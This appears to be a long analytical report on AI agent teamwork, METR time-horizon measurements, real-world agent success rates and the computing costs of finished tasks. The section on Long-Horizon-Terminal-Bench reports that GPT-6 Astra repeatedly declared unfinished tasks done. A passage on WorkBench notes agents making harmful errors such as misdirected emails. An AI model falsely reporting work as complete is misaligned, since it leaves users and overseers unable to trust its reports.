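| Token budget | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | Beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Bug fixes | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Bug fixes | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 | 97 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 65.3 | 91.8 |

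Many agents in the larger budget teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator, except in the largest groups.

The agents often failed even though one of them had the necessary information. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's agents failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Messaging could even hurt performance, as Opus 5's agents did 11.5 points better when they could not message each other and had only the shared calendar and patient notes. The remedy that worked was a set of instructions, including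 one never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit.

Timing mattered more in the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed episodes, but that agent had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which Opus 5's team had failed. With no changes, the team honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns. Letting only a leader place the order raised this only to 47.4%, but software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

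These remedies are easy to apply, which suggests that the failures come more from how people set up the teams than from a fixed limit on what copies can do. But the researchers designed each remedy for one setting, after seeing what had gone wrong there. A coordinator given the same extra instructions might also have improved. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often coordinate agents by fixing their roles in advance, and predicts that training for teamwork will become more important as tasks get longer.

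The experiments also only partly test the main argument for AI organisations, which is that sharing everything would help. In both studies the agents worked in separate contexts and communicated through messages, files and shared tools, much as people do. No agent received a colleague's full working record. The coordinator came closest to complete sharing because it saw every request, and it usually did better than an unaided team. This supports the argument, at least for jobs small enough for one agent.

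### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has used a far larger team on a much harder task. In September 2026, the company announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, which is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, the system had 10,000 agents and used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel equates this to 4,000 years of full-time human thought.

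A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to produce that many tokens, but it might have needed fewer to do the same job. If Ord's estimate held for a team this large, 10,000 agents would do 80 to 625 times as much work as one agent, so one agent could have done the job in between ten months and six years. This is a large extrapolation, and Brown told Patel that there is little good science on teams of this size.

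Brown said that the success came mainly from a general and very strong model, and that using many agents contributed at most 10%, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of the interview. Imas and colleagues apply this figure to recent breakthroughs in general, but in 许's account Brown was speaking about Navier–Stokes. The figure is also one researcher's judgement, not a measurement. Even if he is right, the extra agents could have saved months or years of waiting.

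The same account gives some evidence that the agents cooperated. It describes agents that divided up work, checked one another and formed hierarchies on their own. But Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers still find such cooperation hard to train, because agents easily settle into working independently. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will make AI dramatically more capable.

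Mathematics is also unusually well suited to large teams. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and only one needs to succeed, provided that the others can recognise its success. A software product, however, needs all its parts to work together. The closest example of agents building one at this scale is FastRender, a web browser that Willison (2026) describes as the work of thousands of parallel agents. It came out of research at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, on coordinating large numbers of agents on long projects. A browser has many interdependent parts, so agents were already dividing up large software projects in January 2026. Parity with a human team would also require a product that is as good and costs no more.

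### Shared blind spots

Using many copies to try different approaches helps only if they do not all choose the same one. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents, each of which could request resource A, request resource B or wait. To finish all eight available jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. Each agent's instructions included a number, which was the same for every agent in some groups and different for each agent in others.

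In one set of results, the agents requested A about equally often with the same number (160 times out of 216) and with different numbers (158 times). Both averages are between six and seven requests per group, which is what the task needed. But a group whose nine agents all choose A, or all choose B, still has the wrong split. Different numbers produced more of a mixture within groups, and with them 9 of the 24 groups finished every job.

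Varying the instructions is an easy way to stop too many copies from making the same choice, but it may do less to prevent mistakes that come from what the model learned in training. Suppose each reviewer of the accounting software misses 10% of its errors. Three independent reviewers would together miss only 0.1%. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and no copy can detect 8% of the errors, a thousand copies will still miss that 8%.

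A firm could mix models from different developers, which should share fewer blind spots. It would then need a way to tell which model was right. When Azhar, Warren and their colleague Rohit Krishnan blended the answers of several models, the result kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to pick out one correct argument from thousands of wrong ones. The software team can test its tax calculations in a similar way, but it has no such test to show which features customers will pay for.

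## Which work AI completes as well as people

The sceptics' next premise is that AI does not yet match organisations on whole jobs. Most of the evidence comes from smaller tasks: programming problems, office errands, and jobs that staff at AI companies hand to agents. AI already matches skilled people on many of these. It does worse when the work is long and messy, or when nobody can check the result quickly. People disagree about how fast those weaknesses are disappearing.

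### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculated it from a set of 228 software tasks:

1. METR writes instructions for each task and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. A typical task is to write a particular function or to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.
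2. Software engineers attempt the task against the clock, usually about four times in total. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's "human time".
3. Each AI attempts the task several times without help. The time it takes does not count.
4. For each AI, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success, p, to the human time, t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
5. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%, which is 2^(α/β).

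In this formula, α reflects the AI's ability, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.6, an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 5.4 hours. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI is reliable on every shorter task, nor does it mean that the AI works for 27 hours without stopping.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks and found faster growth since 2023, with horizons doubling every 131 days. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce.

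### The November 2026 results

By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so METR added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

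If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, one person's working year, in about 22 months, and 20,000 hours, a year's work for the ten-person software team, about 12 months later. This extrapolation is the simplest form of the optimists' argument. But a 50% success rate is too low for a product, and the work of ten people who work at once and depend on one another is different from one very long task.

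The human times are also uncertain. In the 228-task set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves rose or fell by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or too low by about as much as times differ between individuals.

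An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. This would change the forecast little, because a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of growth at the current pace. An error in the trend would matter far more, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who work faster, then those tasks are longer than their measured times suggest, and the true doubling time differs from the estimate.

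Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows the shape of the curve between 27 hours and 2,000, so the models' progress could slow down or speed up there.

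### Work that is hard to check

The 27-hour figure covers tasks that a program can mark. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

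The usual explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can mark thousands of attempts in an hour, but badly for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is a matter of opinion or takes months to appear. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found in its own data that the speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

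Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that sceptics mistake AI's weaker performance on some tasks for a lack of progress on them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but thinks it is probably still improving fast. He sees this as a difference of degree, because the same training methods work on these tasks but take longer, and skills that a model learns on checkable tasks partly carry over.

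Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. That makes Todd's "couple of years" hard to confirm or refute. A move from clearly below a bar to just above it is good evidence of improvement, but it does not give a growth rate to extend to 2030.

The software team's programmers and testers therefore do the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest, while the product manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

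### Jobs that OpenAI's staff hand to agents

Real work often lacks the clear instructions that come with benchmark tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on the jobs that its research staff gave to coding agents. The table shows the estimated share of these jobs that agents completed without human help, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

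| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company that looked only at the average would expect too little from agents at monitoring and far too much at writing this code.

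These are real jobs, but the measurements are less reliable than METR's. For a similar analysis published in September, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each job had succeeded and left out those with unclear results. The human times were also estimates. The mix of jobs changes too, because researchers give agents more ambitious work as the agents improve. If the October jobs were harder than the March jobs of the same length, the table understates the progress. But researchers presumably keep back some jobs that they expect an agent to fail, which makes the success rates higher than they would be across all of the researchers' work.

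In the six months before the September report, more than half of AI agents' successful jobs in the 4–8-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in OpenAI's view, "humans are still central to AI development".

Even so, agents had begun to take over some of the help that colleagues give one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The head of engineering in the software team might notice the same change, with programmers asking an agent instead of a colleague why a build had failed.

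### Whether benchmarks overstate real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's data and similar data from Google discredit forecasts based on time horizons. He finds that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The projections in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

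Naam's ratios are for models matched to those the companies use internally. He also compares the companies' figures with his estimate of the 80% horizon for the best models available on 1 September 2026, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google, so agents inside those companies could reliably complete only jobs of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

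The 26.7-hour horizon in Naam's comparison was estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and was not measured by METR. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the matching 80% horizon would be 5.4 hours, and the gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would still be very large, at 27-fold instead of 133-fold.

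OpenAI's table allows a rough check that does not depend on the ECI. The check takes 2.8 hours as the typical length of the shorter jobs and 5.7 hours as that of the longer ones, then draws the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

With only two points per curve, these numbers could easily be far off, especially at 80%, which lies outside the range of the data. But they support Naam's claims that agents can reliably do only very short jobs and that this has improved slowly. His argument depends heavily on the choice of 80%, though. At 50%, the horizon in real work doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 2.2 hours to 2,000 hours in about four years, roughly two years later than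 on METR's trend.

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the jobs may have been impossible. The first affects the size of his ratios but not the table above. The second is hard to judge because Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR (2026) did test Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

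Impossible jobs could explain much of the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons in OpenAI's figures. A researcher might ask an agent to analyse a file that no longer exists, or to fix a fault that is really in someone else's system. If 15% of jobs were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon would then stay very short however good the agents became, while the 50% horizon kept growing, which is roughly the pattern in the figures. People would fail at those jobs too, so a fair comparison needs the human success rate on the same requests, which might be well below 100%.

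This only partly supports the optimistic view. A good employee who receives an impossible request finds out why it is impossible and proposes a better one. If agents don't, the person who made the request still has to do that work.

### Short office tasks and long ones

Two office benchmarks differ even more sharply. WorkBench has 690 short tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, website statistics and a project board. A typical task is to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting. The agent can take up to 20 steps, and a program then compares the final state of the office with the correct one.

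In 2024 the best agent, using GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks in the WorkBench benchmark. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. Some of that gain came from repairs to the benchmark, which had marked some correct answers wrong. In their tests, the same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the repaired one. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

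Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks in WorkBench, but the benchmark has no human score to compare this with. WorkBench also records harmful mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person. These fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Fable 5. Since Fable 5 failed at 2.3% of tasks in total, about four in five of its failures did some harm, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's. This contradicts Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways".

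*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, read the amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, find employee details in an old report, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

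The best system in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks but scored 83.5% on a version of the older, shorter test. People can do the long tasks, since two of them worked through each one from start to finish during quality checks.

Part of the drop comes from small chances of failure compounding across checkpoints. Each task has about 27, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass them all only a quarter of the time. But Opus 4.8 earned only 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it was missing far more than an occasional detail. Agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

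These habits would hurt a team most. An agent that forgot one customer's requirement, or missed a message that the tax rules had changed, could write excellent code for the wrong product. Newer models than Opus 4.8 have come out, and given how quickly WorkBench scores rose, the 20.6% figure is unlikely to remain current for long.

Two tests from autumn 2025 compared AI's work directly with that of professionals. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced workers from 44 occupations compared pieces of work by AI and by a professional, such as legal briefs or spreadsheets, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, including animation, architecture and data analysis. The best agent produced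 acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both results predate the current models, so they show only what AI could do then. At that time, it was close to matching professionals on single documents but could complete very few whole projects.

In a similar test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six current models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI is a small research organisation whose work demands a lot of judgement, so agents might do better in a firm with more routine work. But the result fits with METR's: a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what a particular employer expects.

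### Learning on the job

None of these measures covers a team's work over months. A choice the software team makes in January, such as how to store customers' accounts, may cause no trouble until a large customer arrives in September, so it would pass a test that ends after a day or a week.

METR's engineers also work from written instructions, as the AI does. The software team's programmers have spent months with their own code and customers, so they know which parts of the code break and which shortcuts are safe. An AI that matched a newcomer on a two-day task might still be slower or less reliable than a programmer who has maintained that code for a year.

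One objection is that AI agents learn less on the job than people do. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can keep notes and reread them, but it starts its hundredth job with the same underlying abilities as its first. A new employee who gets a report wrong in the first week hears why, and by the third month needs much less help. Some of what the employee has learned, such as a feel for what the boss will accept, is hard to put in notes.

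Training on the job would not easily solve this with current methods. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and a product manager may launch only four versions of a product in a year. People can learn a lot from four launches, because they can work out why each one succeeded or failed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat learning speed as a separate requirement in their forecast, and give AI only a 40% chance of learning faster than people by 2043, even if developers find the right algorithms for AGI.

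AI may not need to learn as a person does, because its developers keep replacing it with newer models. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on OpenAI's 2–4-hour jobs doubled from 23% to 46%. Few employees improve that much in seven months. Copies of an agent can also pool their experience. A thousand copies working for a thousand firms might encounter 4,000 product launches in a year, and the next model could learn things from them that no single product manager could learn in a lifetime.

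New models mainly bring better general skills. They lack knowledge specific to a team, such as why it rejected a feature last spring, and firms may not want a supplier to train on that kind of information. An agent would have to get it from the team's records. It could in principle read every message the team has ever sent, which no new employee would do, but access to the records is not yet enough. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* lost track of instructions during tasks that take a person an hour or two.

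Todd argues that better learning algorithms would remove the problem. He thinks developers can probably test such algorithms quickly and objectively, so searching for them would be among the tasks AI already does best. In that case, he argues, the breakthrough could come in as little as a year. Without it, he expects four more years of existing trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many of the tasks that are hard to check.

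The one-year figure depends on those tests being quick. An algorithm meant to help an agent learn a job over months could do well in a day-long test and still fail by the third month, so developers would need a short test that reliably predicts the longer result.

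## What the computation for a finished task costs

The sceptics' third premise is that using AI for the work it cannot yet do would cost at least as much as employing people. That cost includes both computing and people's time checking the results, but only the computing depends on chips. Two analyses of METR's data reach opposite conclusions about whether computing costs already limit AI.

### Ord's hourly cost

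In the December 2025 essay where he complained that METR's charts leave out cost, Ord pointed out that leading models had grown 4,000-fold in size over seven years and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Researchers had also made models far more efficient, so the net effect on cost was unclear. If costs had grown faster than task lengths, he argued, METR's records would show what is possible but not what is practical, as Formula 1 racing does.

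He calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR could not readily supply this number because it runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending includes a lot of waste. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the spending and the task length leaves the hourly cost unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs.

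For each model, he drew the leftmost of these lines that still touched the model's curve. They touch where the model's hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Past that point, 1% more spending buys less than 1% more task length. The saturation point comes further along, where 1% more length takes 10% more money. He admits that the 10% figure is arbitrary, but the saturation point falls roughly where the curves visibly flatten.

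| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |

At $350 an hour, running o3 on a 1.5-hour task would cost $525, and o3 would fail half the time. An engineer would do the task for $180.

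Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend was partly due to unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical uses of agents would fall increasingly far behind the trend.

He also listed reasons for caution. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend. Some curves turned upward at the end because models had not submitted their answers until the last moment. Most importantly, METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one, o1, so the true figures for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower. He therefore advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. But he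 kept to the broader argument, writing in a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he would not be surprised if horizons kept growing partly because of higher spending on inference.

### A reply based on individual runs

A critic who replied to Ord in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs instead of its chart. For each model, the critic selected tasks the model had completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. The critic then multiplied the tokens in each run by their price to get the computing cost, and divided that by the cost of a person to get the cost ratio.

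For the best models at the time, the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The ten-person software team costs $2 million a year. At 3%, the computing would cost $60,000 a year if all the team's work came in pieces that a model could finish and every attempt succeeded.

The critic also tested what happens when a firm limits its spending. For tasks of a given length, the critic multiplied the chance that a model succeeds by the chance that a successful run costs less than the limit. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost. If high spending had driven METR's trend, a tight limit should have slowed the growth.

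### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

In the critic's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $120 to $240 per task, so GPT-5 cost about 1% as much or less. But when the critic applied Ord's method to the same data, GPT-5's 50% horizon reached one to two hours only with a budget of more than $10 per task, about eight times the median cost.

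The gap arises because METR calculates a horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. A typical success on a one-to-two-hour task does not need the extra money. With the larger budget, GPT-5 can finish some tasks that take people four hours or more, and those successes shift the whole curve, including the point where it crosses 50%, towards longer tasks. Ord's method then divides the budget needed for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

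The critic estimates that the method overstates the hourly cost of a typical success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could create a false trend or hide a real one. Even the overstated figures were only $5 to $59 an hour, less than half the human rate. The critic priced GPT-5 and o3 at their own rates instead of o1's, which probably explains much of the difference from Ord's $120 and $350.

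The two methods also measure different costs. Ord's method gives the amount a buyer must be prepared to spend on any one task to get the full ability that METR reports, though most successful runs cost much less. The critic's method gives the cost of a run already known to have succeeded. A firm also pays for failed runs, so it needs a third number, its total spending divided by the number of tasks finished.

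In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) describes a version of this number called the cost-of-pass, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If a successful run costs s, a failed run costs f and the chance of success is p, the cost of each success is

s + f × (1 − p)/p.

If GPT-5 succeeds half the time, and a successful run costs $1.29 and a failed one $10, a finished task would cost $11.29 on average. That is nearly nine times the critic's figure, but only about 6% of the $180 a person would charge for an hour and a half.

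### The effect of counting only successes

Counting only successful runs makes AI look cheaper for two reasons. First, a run ends when it succeeds, but a failing run may continue until the money runs out. Second, among tasks that take people equally long, models probably succeed most often at those that need the fewest tokens. The critic accepts that the 3% figure may be too low for these reasons and relies more on the absence of a trend.

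Two checks support that. The first measured cost ratios at each model's 80% horizon, where most runs succeed and there are fewer failures to leave out. The ratios were still well below 1 and showed no upward trend. The second added the failed runs back in. This raised the median cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models.

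The spending limits are better evidence than either check because they also cap the cost of failed runs. If a firm stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost and half the runs succeed, it pays at most 1/16 of the human cost per success, or about 6%. Affordable horizons grew almost as fast under this limit as with no limit. The calculation assumes that an agent with a small budget would work as the agents in METR's records did with large ones. An agent that was told its budget might plan for it and do better.

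On METR's tasks, then, the critic is right that the growth in horizons was not due to high computing costs. Research that METR cites supports this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks more reliably, not by using less computing for the same result. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and the calculation covers task lengths at which models succeed at least half the time. Costs could be very different for work that models usually fail at or that can always be improved further.

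### When extra spending stops helping

In July 2026, METR studied open-ended work of this kind using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that cutting the training time by another 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave agents the same task and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement.

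The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. With the best agents, a small budget was better spent on AI than on people, but the reverse was true above $3,000, which buys about 20 hours of human work.

Firms cannot avoid diminishing returns by running the agent twice. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has fewer left to find. This supports Ord's idea that returns diminish past a certain point, although his method of calculating the cost at that point was unreliable. A firm could still save money by starting with an agent and switching to people when the agent's progress slows.

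Experiments on rented chips made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a cost ratio based on tokens alone would have left out most of the spending. METR thinks, though, that its agents ran more experiments than necessary.

### GPT-6 Astra's bill in October 2026

The models in Ord's analysis are now old, and newer ones attempt much larger tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks include rewriting three software libraries, working through legal matters involving about 600 documents, and playing chess against a very strong program. Each run could last up to three hours and counted as a success if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

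OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37 of the 77, and was by far the most expensive model. Its average cost was $101 for a task it solved and $664 for a task it failed. Its total cost, including failed tasks, was $838 per solved task.

The three figures are consistent if Astra solved 36 tasks and failed 40. Li and colleagues count 36 solves in their analysis of half-hourly checks, one fewer than in the final scores. On that count, the successes cost 36 × $101 = $3,636 and the failures cost 40 × $664 = $26,560, or 88% of the $30,196 total. Dividing the total by the 36 successes gives $839 each, a dollar more than the published figure because of rounding.

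Counting only successful runs, as the critic did for METR's tasks, would therefore understate Astra's cost by a factor of eight. This choice made much less difference for most models in METR's data, perhaps because they could usually finish their tasks or give up on them quickly. Astra did not give up in its failed runs, but signalled that it had finished an average of 24 times per run, and each time the testing software rejected the result and made it continue.

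Failed runs are expensive partly because they are long. The model rereads a growing record at every step, so each hour costs more than the one before. Across all 15 models, the third hour accounted for 51% of spending but only 21% of solves. A solve in the first hour cost $90, compared with $708 in the third.

A firm could save much of this cost by stopping runs sooner. Astra made 34 of its 36 solves within an hour. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending. If the same was true of Astra, a one-hour limit would have cut its total bill to about $5,500, or roughly $160 per success. The published costs also leave out the discounts that providers give for text a model has recently processed, which would save most on long runs. The $838 is therefore close to the most that a careful buyer would pay.

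The table shows how the cost varies between models. The costs per success for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol follow from the other two columns.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task attempted | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $3.71 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32.09 | $145 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32 | $67.60 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397.16 | $838 |

Astra solved five more tasks than GPT-5.6-sol and cost about $25,400 more over the whole test, or about $5,100 for each extra task solved. Most of this difference comes from the higher price OpenAI charged for Astra, its newest model. Astra used only 18% more tokens per task, but each token cost about five times as much. Ord was mainly worried about a different cause of rising costs, that models would need ever more computing for each task.

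### What a person would cost on the same tasks

Li and colleagues give no human times or costs, so nobody can calculate a true cost ratio for these tasks. At Ord's $120 an hour, $838 pays for about seven hours of work, so Astra was cheaper than people only if an expert would have needed more than seven hours for the average task it solved. Rewriting three software libraries would probably take a person several days, but a game of chess would take less than seven hours.

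*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough substitute. It collects 94 tasks from seven companies, such as writing investment reports and building phone apps, and estimates that people would need 2,420 hours to do them all, at a cost of $154,000 to $231,000. The average task would take 26 hours and cost $1,640 to $2,460. If the tasks Astra solved were as large as these, its cost ratio would be 0.34 to 0.51 with failures included, and about 0.05 without them.

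These ratios are only illustrative, because the two sets of tasks differ and the human hours in *AlphaEval* are AI estimates that experts adjusted, not measured times. The tasks that Astra solved were also probably among the shorter ones. If they took people a quarter as long as the average *AlphaEval* task, Astra's cost ratio would be between 1.4 and 2. For tasks at the limit of what AI can do, computing might therefore cost anywhere from a small fraction of the human price to twice as much. Better evidence on how long people take would reduce this uncertainty more than better evidence on AI.

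If the ratio were 0.4 for the software team's whole year of work, the computing would cost $800,000, compared with $60,000 at a ratio of 0.03. The computing would still cost less than the team, but the firm would have far less left to pay for checking.

### Old abilities get cheaper and new ones start expensive

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different prices. One is the price of a fixed ability, such as answering a given share of exam questions correctly. The other is the price of the best ability available at the time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

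They found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best results need more and more computing. Watkins, a business professor, calls this combination "model-year" pricing in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026).

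The evidence is weakest for software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of achieving a fixed score on a programming test fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but they had only 13 data points, and their 90% confidence interval runs from a slight rise in price to a 32-fold fall. On a hard science test, where they had more data, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per question. That share was much smaller on the programming and mathematics tests.

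The cost of a given level of ability has also fallen on the office tasks in WorkBench. Styles and Miller report that by June 2026 a freely downloadable model, Qwen3.5, did better than GPT-4 had in 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. It completed 71% of tasks for an average of $0.003 each. A hundredfold fall in a little over two years is close to tenfold a year.

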